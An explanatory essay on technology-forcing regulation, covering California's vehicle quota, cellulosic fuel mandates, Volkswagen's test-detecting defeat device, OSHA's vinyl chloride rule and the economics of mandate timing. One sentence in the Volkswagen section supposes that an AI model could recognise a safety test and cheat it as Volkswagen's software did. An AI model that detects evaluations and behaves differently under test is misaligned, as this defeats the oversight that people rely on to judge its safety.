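California may set its own emission rules only if the EPA grants a waiver from federal law. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked the waiver for the 2022 rule, after lobbying by Toyota, GM and other carmakers. California sued. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) told carmakers in guidance that it would not apply the yearly quota to 2026 models. CARB's *Second Readoption of Emergency Amendment and Adoption of Vehicle Emissions Regulations* (March 2026) confirms that the older emission limits remain in force and that carmakers may comply with the newer ones voluntarily. It explains that CARB can enforce the 2022 rule again only if a court strikes down the revocation.

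In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four older waivers as well, including the one behind the limits California had fallen back on, according to DieselNet's *US judge blocks EPA effort to repeal California emission waivers* (2026). On September 2 a federal judge, Beryl Howell, temporarily blocked the move, because the EPA had always said that waivers were not rules and Congress can use the fast procedure only against rules. The suit over the 2025 revocation was still pending, according to *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules to Congress* (Shepardson, 2026). CARB had retreated in 1996 because of the batteries and the industry. By 2025 carmakers were selling electric cars in large numbers, and the quota was vulnerable mainly because it depended on federal permission.

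### Cellulosic fuel

American ethanol comes mostly from the starch in corn kernels. Cellulosic fuel comes from the tougher material in stalks, grass and wood, and Congress wanted it because its greenhouse-gas emissions were expected to be much lower. The 2007 law required refiners and importers to buy 100 million gallons in 2010, rising to 16 billion in 2022. The figures below are in millions of gallons and come mainly from Williams (2013), the appeals court opinion in *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency*.

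| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in the law | 100 | 250 | 500 |
| Energy Information Administration forecast | 5.0 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| EPA forecast | 5.0 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Actual production | 0 | 0 | almost none |

Congress had anticipated a shortfall. By the end of each November, the EPA has to forecast the next year's production, basing its figure on an estimate from the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office. If the forecast is below the target, the EPA must cut the requirement to match it. It must then also sell credits that refiners can use in place of the fuel. Before adjustment for inflation, the price of a credit is:

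credit price = $0.25 or ($3.00 − wholesale price of gasoline), whichever is higher

With gasoline at $2.20 a gallon, a credit costs 80 cents. A refiner would therefore pay up to about $3 for a gallon of cellulosic fuel, because it replaces $2.20 of gasoline and saves the refiner from buying an 80-cent credit. The law in effect ensured that producers could sell their fuel at roughly $3 a gallon, up to the amount the EPA had forecast, but for several years hardly any of them could supply fuel at that price.

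The waiver protected refiners only if the EPA's forecast was realistic. If the forecast was too high, refiners had to buy credits in place of fuel that had not been produced. The EPA admitted that it had weighed uncertainty against "the objective of promoting growth in the industry" when it set the 2012 figure. It feared that a low requirement would depress the market. This worry had some basis, since investors are unlikely to build a plant if the requirement only ever follows expected output.

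The American Petroleum Institute, which represents oil companies, sued. In January 2013 the court ruled that the EPA's projections had to aim for accuracy and could not deliberately favor overestimates. It allowed the agency to use producers' own forecasts, provided it treated them with caution. It also let the EPA keep the overall requirement for advanced biofuels, because companies could make up the shortfall with Brazilian-style sugarcane ethanol and with biodiesel. Factories for those fuels already existed and mainly lacked customers.

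Judge Williams accepted that an agency may base a standard on future technology if it identifies the main steps and gives plausible reasons to think the industry can complete them in time. But he summarized the EPA's policy here as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." The EPA put pressure on refiners, while separate companies had to develop the fuel. In the earlier cases, the companies under pressure had the expertise themselves.

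This criticism is strong but incomplete. Carmakers also depended on outside suppliers for catalysts, and refiners could invest in fuel producers, as BP and Shell did. But a carmaker needed a working catalyst to keep selling cars, whereas a refiner that helped cellulosic fuel succeed would raise the next year's forecast, and with it the amount of expensive fuel that all refiners had to buy. The waiver thus gave refiners a reason for regulatory hold-up and turned a technology-forcing target into something close to technology-following regulation.

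### Why the fuel stayed expensive

Even a better-designed law would have faced the chemical difficulty of turning cellulose into fuel. Starch and cellulose are both chains of sugar, but plants use starch to store energy and cellulose for structural support. Cheap enzymes break starch into sugar within hours. In a stalk, the cellulose forms tight crystals surrounded by hemicellulose, another chain of sugars, and lignin, which binds the fibers and makes wood hard. A factory has to open up this structure with heat, pressure and often acid before enzymes can reach the cellulose, and it needs far more enzyme than a corn ethanol factory does. The treatment also produces compounds that slow the yeast. Much of the hemicellulose turns into xylose, a sugar that ordinary brewing yeast cannot ferment, so companies had to engineer new strains.

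The raw material was just as hard to handle. Straw and corn stalks are bulky, so trucks carry little energy per trip, and a factory large enough to be efficient has to collect bales from a wide area. The bales vary in moisture and contain dirt and stones that wear out or jam machinery. Engineers often discover such problems only in a full-size plant, which costs several times as much per gallon of capacity as a corn ethanol plant. DuPont, which had succeeded with CFC substitutes, opened a 30-million-gallon plant in Iowa in 2015 and gave up on it two years later.

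The 2014 collapse in oil prices made investors more cautious, but the credit formula offset some of the effect on producers. A lack of public money is also a poor explanation, because the Department of Energy had offered up to $385 million toward six commercial plants in 2007, and several of the companies still abandoned their projects. Combining research funding with a mandate therefore does not guarantee success, at least when the remaining problems appear only at full scale.

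For 2022, the EPA cut the cellulosic fuel target from 16 billion gallons to 630 million, about 4% of the original. Nearly all of what companies supplied was gas from landfills and other waste, which the EPA had begun to count as cellulosic in 2014. The gas did have climate benefits, but Congress had in mind liquid fuel made from grass and stalks.

### The diesel cars that passed the test

CARB could count the missing electric cars, and the EPA could count the missing gallons. With diesel cars, regulators saw only passing results.

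A diesel engine runs with excess air, which saves fuel but prevents a three-way catalyst from removing nitrogen oxides. Engineers can recirculate exhaust to cool the flame, but that produces more soot. They can trap the nitrogen oxides on a special catalyst, but the engine has to burn extra fuel to clean it. They can also inject a urea solution that converts the gases to nitrogen, but that requires another tank and regular refills. Each option makes the car more expensive, less fuel-efficient or less convenient. The American limit for Volkswagen's diesels was 0.07 grams per mile, less than a fifth of the 0.4 grams that carmakers had failed to meet in the 1970s.

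In the official test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed schedule of speeds, so every car has covered the same distance at any given time. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues analyzed the software in Volkswagen's engine computers and found how the company exploited this. The software continually compared the distance driven with the time since the engine started. While the figures matched a known test, the car kept its emission controls fully on. When they didn't, as on almost any real journey, the car switched to settings that let out more nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later added a check on the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers.

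Regulators call this kind of software a defeat device. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as they would have with the controls working, according to Chemistry World's *Car firm dodged nitrogen oxide pollution limits using software that detected testing*. Forty times the limit is 2.8 grams per mile, close to the 3.1 grams that the government allowed in 1974.

Varying the emission controls is not illegal in itself. Scientific American explains that most cars adjust them under heavy load, for example to climb a steep hill or protect engine parts, so an inspector who finds higher emissions on a hill still has to work out why. Fiat used a cruder method than Volkswagen in its 500X, which cut back its controls 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, when many tests are over. CarNewsCafe's *International Team Reveals Mechanisms of VW, Fiat Software Emissions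 Defeat Codes* reports that the researchers examined about 900 versions of engine software and found a possible defeat device in more than 400.

### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, discovered the excess emissions partly by accident. It knew that European diesels polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, but it expected American versions to be cleaner because the limits were stricter, and it hoped to use them as a good example. In 2013 it paid engineers at West Virginia University to put portable analyzers in three diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit, and a Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. A BMW was generally at or below it.

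CARB and the EPA investigated. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update, but CARB still found high emissions when it tested the updated cars. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after the EPA threatened not to approve its 2016 models. It had been selling the cars in the United States for about six years.

The BMW result shows that the limit was achievable, at least in a large and expensive car. Volkswagen had pretended to meet it cheaply. In the 1970s, Honda's engine had shown officials that a strict limit was within reach. Volkswagen's cars gave them false evidence of the same kind, and put companies that had spent the money to comply at a disadvantage.

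Regulators had to make the test harder to recognize, because more time or research funding would not have solved this problem and a stricter limit would have increased the reward for cheating. Within days of the scandal, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests under conditions they could not predict. The European Union, which had already been developing a road test, began to require one for new models in September 2017. Its limit for diesels was 80 milligrams per kilometer in the laboratory, but it at first allowed 2.1 times as much on the road, or 168 milligrams, partly to account for measurement error. It later lowered the multiple to 1.43.

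Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers who analyzed the software, said in a UC San Diego release that laboratory tests on rollers were "just not enough anymore". The ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* describes a seven-step method of looking for suspicious changes by testing the vehicle instead of reading its code. Such methods make cheating harder, but any fixed and predictable test can still be cheated, including a safety test that an AI model can recognize.

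### Selection bias in the case record

People who write about technology forcing choose from the mandates they have heard of, and they are more likely to have heard of the ones that worked. If half of 20 mandates succeed, but researchers study eight of the successes and only two of the failures, the success rate in their work will be 80% instead of 50%. Nobody knows the real proportions, and the bias can also run the other way. Volkswagen's fraud drew attention because it was a scandal, while a standard that an industry met on time without complaint may attract no study. The failures most likely to go unstudied are the dull ones, such as a proposal that an agency quietly dropped.

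California's quota shows that the verdict on a policy can depend on when it is studied. In 2001 the quota looked like a costly mistake. Wesseling, Farla and Hekkert (2015), in *Exploring car manufacturers' responses to technology-forcing regulation*, and McConnell and Leard (2021), in *Pushing New Technology into the Market*, returned to it after electric cars had begun to sell. If batteries had stayed expensive, the quota would probably have attracted far less interest, even though CARB's 1990 decision would have been the same.

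The evidence cited within a case can be selective too. CARB paid for the study by Burke and colleagues, which set out to catalog the quota's benefits but not its costs. They surveyed 134 clean-transport companies in California, many of which stood to gain from the rule. Only 22 replied, and 80% of those said the quota had been important to their business. Burke and colleagues warned that the sample was small. Vergis and Mehta later repeated the 80% figure and mentioned the 134 companies, but not that only 22 had replied.

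Governments also choose which mandates to attempt. Officials set the first fuel-economy targets after studying technology that mostly existed, so the success of those targets is weak evidence about the odds for something like cellulosic fuel. A fairer sample would include every demanding standard that an agency issued under one law over a given period and track the outcome of each. The comparison between catalysts and the delayed airbag is closer to such a sample than most comparisons are.

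Selection bias makes any overall success rate unreliable. It matters less for evidence about how a particular company behaved, such as DuPont's decision to stop and later restart its research on CFC substitutes.

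## Vinyl chloride and the legal meaning of "feasible"

The court that reviewed the cellulosic fuel targets faulted the EPA for expecting too much of an industry, but regulators can also expect too little. Under many laws, how much they can require depends on a feasibility clause, which limits a legal duty to what is technically or economically achievable. A well-known American dispute over such a clause concerned vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. In 1974 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, cut the permitted concentration in factory air from 500 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm, although it had no evidence that any manufacturer had reached that level.

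### The cancer evidence

In January 1974 the chemical company B.F. Goodrich told federal health officials that three men who had worked at its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver. Doctors normally saw no more than 20 to 30 cases of this cancer a year. Other companies soon reported deaths too, and the total reached 13.

*Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), the Second Circuit appeals court's opinion on the new limit, recounts earlier warnings. In 1949 a Soviet study found liver damage in 15 of 45 vinyl chloride workers. Dow Chemical recommended a limit of 50 ppm in 1961, but the industry kept to 500 ppm. By January 1973 manufacturers had learned that European researchers had found tumors in rats at 250 ppm, but did not tell the US government's workplace health institute until July.

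OSHA issued an emergency limit of 50 ppm in April 1974. Four days later, a laboratory working for the manufacturers' trade association reported the same liver cancer in mice at 50 ppm. No expert could name a safe level, so OSHA set the limit at about the lowest concentration instruments could reliably detect. The final rule allowed an average of 1 ppm over eight hours, with peaks of up to 5 ppm for 15 minutes.

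### The forecasts and the ruling

The Labor Department's consulting firm, Foster D. Snell, concluded that engineering could reduce airborne vinyl chloride to 2–5 ppm in vinyl chloride plants and 10–15 ppm in PVC plants, and that anything lower was uncertain or infeasible. It estimated that reaching 2–5 ppm would raise the price of vinyl chloride by 4%, from 7.41 to 7.69 cents a pound, while reaching the lowest detectable level would raise it by 72%. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study for Congress, reports that OSHA's consultant put the total cost at about $1 billion. Opponents argued that the rule would threaten the survival of most plants.

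OSHA admitted that everyone's predictions, including its own, were largely guesswork. It expected companies to eventually reach 1 ppm for most jobs most of the time, perhaps with new technology. Its best evidence was recent progress. Goodrich had testified that it cut average levels at several plants from 35–40 ppm early in the year to 12–13 ppm by the summer hearings.

The manufacturers sued and lost. Tom Clark, a retired Supreme Court justice sitting on the appeals court, held in January 1975 that OSHA could require companies to develop new technology. He wrote that the manufacturers "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities". They had also called the 50 ppm limit impossible, then made large improvements within weeks.

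This was a much easier test than the one the EPA had faced two years earlier in *International Harvester*, when Judge Leventhal required it to show that its method of prediction was reliable. The Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* said the court had dealt "almost cursorily" with whether industry could comply. But a mistaken forecast would have done less damage here, because the rule required engineering controls only as far as they were feasible. Where the air still exceeded 1 ppm, workers had to wear respirators. A company that couldn't meet the limit with engineering controls alone could therefore stay open, whereas a carmaker without a working catalyst could not legally sell its cars.

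### What compliance cost

The industry complied fully within 18 months. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, manufacturers reported in a later survey that they had spent $228 million to $278 million, about a quarter of the forecast. Production capacity fell slightly, but the industry showed little sign of financial strain.

OSHA had expected most of the changes. Companies sealed leaks, improved ventilation, automated processes and redesigned reactors, the vessels in which vinyl chloride turns into PVC. At many plants, workers had been climbing into the reactors to chip hardened plastic off the walls, although other plants already used machines or high-pressure water. The main surprise was a "stripping" process, commercialized within a year of the rule, which removes leftover vinyl chloride from the plastic. It also helped protect workers at the many factories that shape PVC into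 pipes and flooring, because heating the plastic releases any gas still trapped in it.

The gap between $1 billion and $278 million may only mean that the forecast was wrong. There is stronger evidence that the rule changed companies' behavior. They had kept the 500 ppm limit for 13 years after Dow's recommendation, and exposure fell quickly once OSHA intervened. Lawsuits and union pressure over the deaths would probably have forced some improvement anyway, but there is little reason to think every company would have gone to 1 ppm. The stripping process was on the market within a year, so it was probably already in development, and the rule may have sped up its adoption more than its invention.

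### Are forecasts usually too high?

People who think regulators routinely overestimate costs often cite vinyl chloride. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compares government cost forecasts with later estimates for 25 environmental and workplace rules. It counts forecasts within 25% of the later estimate as accurate.

| Forecast | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
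|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution removed | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

For EPA and OSHA rules alone, forecasts of unit cost were too low about as often as they were too high. Total costs often came in below the forecast because the rules achieved less than the agencies had expected. A low total can therefore be misleading, as it was for OSHA's 1978 limit on lead in workplace air. OSHA estimated that companies that recover lead from old batteries and scrap would need to invest $150 million, in 1992 dollars, but by 1994 they had invested no more than $20 million. They had mostly given workers respirators and protective clothing instead of cleaning the air, and most plants still exceeded even the old limit, which was four times as high. OSHA had also counted on a new smelting process, but the only American smelter to use it went bankrupt.

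Some rules did cost more than expected. Harrington and colleagues found that the EPA had substantially underestimated the cost of its vehicle inspection program, partly because repairs reduced emissions much less than it had assumed. Hospitals spent somewhat more than OSHA had forecast on controlling ethylene oxide, a sterilizing gas, though many chose to cut levels well below the legal limit. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2023) examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules in *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* and found that companies often complied in ways the agency had not predicted, which could raise or lower costs.

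Even if most forecasts are too high, that does not prove bias, as the EPA economist Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, points out. Suppose a rule has an 80% chance of costing $50 million and a 20% chance of costing $300 million. The correct average forecast is:

0.8 × $50 million + 0.2 × $300 million = $100 million

This forecast is right on average, but it will be too high four times out of five. The average ratio of forecast to actual cost is also misleading. Here it is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × ⅓, or about 1.7, which looks like a 70% overestimate. Simpson ran a regression on 18 pairs of forecast and actual costs and could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased. With only 18 pairs, the test could easily have missed a real bias, but it does suggest that the forecasts were often far off, whether too high or too low.

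There is also a legal reason to expect OSHA's cost forecasts to be high. The agency has to convince a court that companies can comply, so it bases its estimates on equipment with a proven record. In 1987 it assumed that metal foundries would reduce formaldehyde by adding ventilation and enclosing machinery, at $11.4 million a year. Most of them instead switched to existing resins that contained less formaldehyde, and the industry spent about $6 million. Although the estimate was a poor prediction, it was adequate to show that the limit was feasible. The Office of Technology Assessment found that OSHA had judged technical feasibility correctly for seven of eight rules and economic feasibility for six.

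### How American courts read "feasible"

The 1970 workplace safety law requires OSHA to limit a toxic substance to the level that best protects workers' health "to the extent feasible". Judge Wright gave the most detailed reading of that phrase in *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1980), a case about OSHA's lead rule.

A limit is technically feasible if there is a reasonable possibility that the typical company can develop and install controls that meet it in most of its operations. It is economically feasible if the cost is unlikely to threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure, even though some weak companies may close.

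OSHA has to prove both, but it can rely on predictions. It may set a limit that no plant has ever met if it has substantial evidence that companies working hard and in good faith could develop the means to meet it in the time allowed. Once a court has upheld the limit, a company that wants to be excused has to show that it cannot comply. The court accepted OSHA's prediction for the lead smelters, over a dissent, but the prediction turned out to be largely wrong. A legal finding of feasibility therefore means only that the agency's prediction was reasonable at the time.

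The Supreme Court limited OSHA's power in one decision and confirmed it in another. In 1980 the Court struck down a limit for benzene, which causes leukemia. OSHA had cut the limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm under its policy of reducing exposure as far as feasible for any carcinogen without a known safe level. Under the leading opinion, OSHA first had to show that existing exposure posed a "significant risk". A one-in-a-billion chance of death would clearly not qualify, but one in a thousand might. The vinyl chloride limit would probably have survived this test, given the deaths and the mouse study, but OSHA could no longer rely on scientific uncertainty alone.

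The benzene decision may also have made later rules less demanding. In 1993 the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, complained that OSHA was regulating carcinogens to a risk of about one death per 1,000 workers, while the EPA aimed for between one in 10,000 and one in a million in its clean-air rules.

In 1981 the Court rejected textile companies' argument that OSHA also had to show that the benefits of its cotton dust limit justified the costs. It held that "feasible" meant "capable of being done", and that Congress had already chosen to put workers' health ahead of cost. The mills spent about $83 million a year to comply, compared with a forecast of $280 million, largely because they were replacing old machinery anyway to compete with foreign producers. The share of workers with crippling lung disease fell from 20% to about 1%.

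OSHA had rejected a limit half as high for yarn-making because it could not show that most plants could meet it most of the time, although some already did in some operations. A feasibility clause read this way can require an industry to go beyond its current practice, but it bases the limit on what the typical company can achieve rather than the best one.

### Other wordings and what they encourage

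The table arranges five legal phrases roughly from technology-following to technology-forcing.

| Wording | Where it applies | How strict the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| "So far as is reasonably practicable" | British workplaces, under a 1974 act | Employers must take any precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk |
| "Adequately demonstrated" | New US power plants | The EPA bases limits on the best system it can show to work, after considering cost |
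| "Maximum feasible" | US fuel economy | NHTSA weighs technology, economic practicability, other rules and the need to save energy |
| "To the extent feasible" | Toxic substances in US workplaces | OSHA sets the most protective limit that the industry can meet and survive |
| "Requisite to protect the public health" | US air-quality standards | The EPA considers health evidence and ignores cost and feasibility |

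The British phrase gets its meaning from a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal said that an employer should weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it. Under the 1974 act, a prosecuted employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, so keeping quiet about its options does not help in court. But the duty covers precautions that are known or that an employer ought to know about, so an employer that pays for research into better precautions may only add to its obligations. The EU's AI Act, which ties some duties to the state of the art, raises a similar problem.

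The "adequately demonstrated" standard puts the burden of proof on the EPA. In a 1973 case about cement plants, an appeals court ruled that the agency could consider what it fairly projected for future plants, so the standard allows some forcing. But it also encourages regulatory hold-up, because it gives power companies a reason to keep trials small and emphasize the trials' faults.

"Maximum feasible" has been less strict in practice than it sounds. NHTSA relied heavily on carmakers' product plans and traditionally paid particular attention to the least capable large manufacturer. A company with a big market share could therefore lower the standard by planning little improvement, as Ford and GM's success in 1985 suggests.

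Because OSHA has to prove that a limit is feasible, the companies it regulates have an incentive, as the carmakers did, to hide what they can do and call the limit impossible. But Goodrich's testimony about its falling exposure levels helped OSHA defend a limit that Goodrich was suing to overturn.

Health-based standards remove this reason for secrecy. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets national air-quality standards, so a company cannot get a weaker standard by hiding what it can do. But feasibility still matters when states decide which plants must cut emissions and how soon. In 1970 people expected the country to meet the first standards within a decade. Harrington and colleagues wrote in 1999 that it was still unclear when, or even whether, it would. Companies can still argue for a later deadline, and they may have to exaggerate the difficulty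 as much to get one as they would to get a weaker standard.

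## The economics of when to impose a mandate

A feasibility clause limits how much a regulator can require, but it does not determine when to require it. The best time depends mainly on how much a mandate would speed up the fall in compliance costs. If costs would fall just as fast without a mandate, the government does best to wait until compliance costs less than the harm it prevents. If costs fall because of the mandate, waiting also delays that fall.

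### Induced innovation

In 1932 the British economist John Hicks argued that when an input becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. This is an example of induced innovation, which is innovation redirected by a change in prices or rules. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2012) cites a case from the American Civil War, when the Union blockade disrupted supplies of American cotton and British inventors turned to machines that could process Indian cotton. The paper also cites Popp's finding that energy-saving patents in the United States between 1970 and 1994 responded to energy prices.

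A mandate can have the same effect as a price. A factory banned from releasing a gas has to spend money to contain it, so it has a reason to look for a cheaper way. But the theory predicts only that firms will change what they try to invent, not that they will invent more in total or earn more.

### The Porter hypothesis

In 1991 Michael Porter of Harvard Business School went further, writing that strict environmental rules "do not inevitably hinder competitive advantage against rivals; indeed, they often enhance it." Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2011), in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, mention ways he thought this could happen, such as using less of an expensive chemical or paying less for waste disposal.

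Jaffe and Palmer, in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, separate three versions of the claim. In the narrow version, performance standards stimulate innovation. In the weak version, environmental regulation in general increases some kinds of innovation. In the strong version, the innovations save so much money that the rule makes firms more profitable.

The weak version is easy to believe, because a firm under a new constraint will look for the cheapest way to comply. But a constraint cannot raise the profit of a firm that was already making the best use of its money, so the strong version can hold only if firms have overlooked profitable opportunities. If a new process costs $10 million and saves $12 million, a well-run firm should have adopted it without a rule. Supporters of the strong version answer that managers do miss such opportunities, and that the shock of a new rule makes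 them look.

Jaffe and Palmer studied 24 American manufacturing industries from the mid-1970s to 1991. They used spending on pollution control to measure how strict the rules were, and tested whether an industry did more research after that spending rose. A 10% increase in pollution-control spending was followed by about 1.5% more research spending. The effect was clearly positive in a third of the industries and clearly negative in one, fabricated metals. The relationship holds only within an industry over time, and it reverses across industries because high-tech industries do a lot of research and spend relatively little on pollution control.

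Jaffe and Palmer found no effect of compliance costs on the number of patents. The extra research may have produced little, but their measure was also imprecise, since it counted all of an industry's patents and not just those for pollution control. Because the patent office sorts inventions by technology, a General Motors patent on a digital controller for fuel injectors would probably count toward the electronics industry. The cost data also left out rules on products, such as car-emission limits. Researchers who counted only the relevant patents, as Taylor and colleagues did for scrubbers, have had clearer results. Lanjouw and Mody, whose work Jaffe and Palmer summarize, found that environmental patents in several countries rose one to two years after compliance costs did.

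More research on pollution can mean less research on something else. Kneller and Manderson (2010) studied British manufacturers from 2000 to 2006 and found that higher pollution-control costs increased environmental research but not total research. The firms may have given up more valuable projects. Jaffe and Palmer raise the same concern about whole economies, because the supply of researchers cannot grow quickly.

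The weak version therefore has good support, if "more innovation" means more of the kind the rule rewards. Studies of the strong version, which mostly look at productivity, have had conflicting results. The European aerosol makers who found a cheaper propellant after giving up CFCs fit the strong version, but DuPont does not, because the profit it expected depended on a cheaper product being restricted.

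### Directed technical change

Firms tend to do research in the areas they already know best, because it is usually most profitable there. In 2012 Daron Acemoglu and colleagues built a model of climate policy around this idea, which economists call directed technical change. Companies that have spent decades on dirty technology profit more from improving it than from starting on a clean alternative. Each year of delay widens the dirty technology's lead and makes the eventual switch more expensive. The best policy in the model combines a carbon tax with subsidies for clean research, because a tax high enough to redirect research on its own would harm production unnecessarily. If clean products are close enough substitutes for dirty ones, the government can withdraw its support once the clean technology has caught up.

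Aghion and colleagues, who included one of the same model's other builders, tested the idea on cars. They collected patents that inventors had filed in Europe, Japan and the United States, which screened out many trivial ones. From 1978 there were about 6,500 "clean" patents, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars, and 18,500 "dirty" ones, for internal combustion engines. They measured a firm's existing knowledge (K) as a stock of patents that loses a fifth of its value each year:

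K(t) = new patents in year t + 0.8 × K(t−1)

Firms built on what they knew. A 10% larger stock of clean patents was associated with 3% more new clean patents. A 10% larger stock of dirty patents was associated with 5.6% more new dirty patents but only 1.4% more clean ones. Firms also filed more clean patents if their inventors worked in countries where other companies did a lot of clean research.

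Fuel taxes differ between countries, and different carmakers sell in different countries, so researchers could compare firms that faced different fuel prices in the same year. A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. In 2005 inventors filed about 60 clean patents for every 100 dirty ones. At that ratio, a 10% price increase would lead to about six more clean patents and about six fewer dirty ones, so it would redirect research without increasing it.

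The researchers then simulated future innovation and found that, with fuel prices at their 2005 level, the stock of clean knowledge would not overtake the dirty stock until well after 2030. A permanent 40% increase in fuel prices would bring that forward to 2020. The same increase had much less effect when they removed the influence of past knowledge from the model. Firms' reliance on what they know delays a change of direction but speeds up progress once the change is under way.

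This is better evidence for acting early than for acting through a mandate. The study found that neither emission rules, as measured by its index, nor research subsidies had a significant effect on clean patents. Subsidies did increase patents for more efficient conventional engines, which had received most of the money.

The case for pairing a rule with research support therefore rests more on theory. *Technology Policy for Energy and the Environment* starts from the idea that several market failures occur together. Polluters do not pay for the harm they do to other people, which a mandate can correct. Inventors also fail to capture the full value of their ideas because competitors copy them, a problem that research funding can correct but a mandate does not.

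### The case for waiting

Option value is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until better information arrives. It is greatest when the spending is irreversible. A power company that builds a scrubber it turns out not to need cannot get most of its money back.

Companies act on this reasoning. *Waiting on the Courts* (2017) examines coal plants during a legal challenge to a pollution rule. Plants that the challenge made less likely to face regulation were less likely to install scrubbers. Instead, they bought expensive emission permits or burned coal with less sulfur, which let them put off the decision about scrubbers until the courts ruled.

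A government can also gain by waiting. It may learn that the harm is smaller than people feared, or that a better remedy exists. An early mandate can lock an industry into whatever technology works by the deadline, as the 1975 emission limits favored catalysts over new engines. It can divert researchers from more valuable work, as Kneller and Manderson's results suggest.

But harm can be irreversible too. A company that scraps its refrigerant factory still cannot take back the CFCs it has released. And when a regulator commits firmly to a rule, waiting can become less valuable for everyone else. In *How Regulations Can Succeed Where Taxes Do Not*, Glazer and Lave (1994) ask why American fuel-economy standards raised mileage more than gasoline prices did. They blame short-sighted buyers and carmakers, but also the rational incentive to delay irreversible investment. Gasoline prices go up and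 down, so a carmaker gains by waiting to see whether an increase lasts before it rebuilds its factories. It has less reason to wait when a standard takes effect on a fixed date.

### A worked example

Suppose that compliance costs 100 a year at first and prevents harm worth 60 a year. Background research lowers the cost by 5% a year. A mandate would make it fall by 15% a year, because firms would learn from practice and compete to find cheaper methods. Without discounting, the total cost of a mandate over ten years is:

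100 × (1 − 0.85^10) ÷ 0.15 ≈ 535

The mandate prevents harm worth 600, so society gains about 65.

| Year | Yearly cost with a mandate | Yearly cost if the government waits | Mandate's running gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | −40 |
| 2 | 85 | 95 | −65 |
| 4 | 61 | 86 | −79 |
| 5 | 52 | 81 | −71 |
| 8 | 32 | 70 | −5 |
| 9 | 27 | 66 | +28 |
| 10 | 23 | 63 | +65 |

The mandate loses money in each of the first four years, and the running total does not turn positive until the ninth. A government that reviewed it after four years would see a loss of 79 and might repeal it just as the yearly results turned positive. ITIF advises regulators to be patient but vigilant during this middle period.

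If the government waits for the cost of compliance to fall below 60, it waits ten years. Nobody spends anything on compliance in that time, but the public suffers harm worth 600. In the eleventh year, compliance costs about 60 if the government waited and 20 if it imposed the mandate at the start, so a longer comparison would favor the mandate more.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 15%.

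| Yearly fall in cost under the mandate | Cost over ten years | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 803 | −203 |
| 10% | 651 | −51 |
| 12% | 601 | −1 |
| 15% | 535 | +65 |
| 20% | 446 | +154 |

The mandate is worthwhile only if it speeds up the yearly fall in costs from 5% to about 12% or more. That is fast compared with scrubbers, whose construction cost halved between 1976 and 2004, a fall of about 2.4% a year. At 2.4%, compliance would cost about 900 over ten years, so the mandate would have to prevent harm worth about 90 a year to break even. A mandate on such a technology therefore has to be nearly worth its cost from the start. Discounting makes a mandate even harder to justify, because the costs come early. At a discount rate of 5%, the gain of 65 shrinks to about 25, and at 10% it disappears.

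Research funding improves the result under either policy. Suppose it adds five percentage points to the yearly fall in cost, with or without a mandate. If the government funds research and waits for the cost to drop below 60, it can impose the mandate after five years and gain about 100 over the decade. If it funds research and imposes the mandate at once, it gains about 154. Neither figure subtracts the cost of the research. The advantage of acting at once would shrink if the mandate and the funding led to the same inventions.

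Uncertainty about the harm can change whether it is better to impose a mandate now or wait. Suppose the harm is equally likely to be 100 or 20 a year, and scientists will know which in a year. The average is still 60, so a mandate imposed now that nobody can repeal still gains 65 on average. If the government waits a year and acts only if the harm is 100, it gains about 207 on average. If it starts now and repeals the mandate if the harm turns out to be 20, it gains almost as much, about 192. Most of the option value in this case therefore comes from being able to stop, though repeal saves less if firms have already built expensive equipment.

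### Regulatory hold-up

When the uncertainty is about cost, the power to repeal gives firms a reason to make slow progress. Suppose the harm is known to be 60, but there is an even chance that the mandate will leave the yearly fall in cost at 5%. A permanent mandate then loses about 69 on average, while one that the government can repeal after seeing the second year's cost gains about 12. But firms can influence that cost. If they get it down to 85, they will pay 535 over the decade. If they get it down only to 95 and the government repeals the mandate, they will have paid 100, a saving of 435.

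Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, models regulatory hold-up when the regulator cannot commit to a standard and does not know how much the industry could achieve. In his model, carmakers spend too little on research if they decide together how much to spend. Breitscheidel and Gersbach (2005), in *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms*, explain why the government can't just punish firms for investing too little. Even if officials can see that a firm has done so, they may be unable to prove it in court, because the firm can always claim that its efforts failed.

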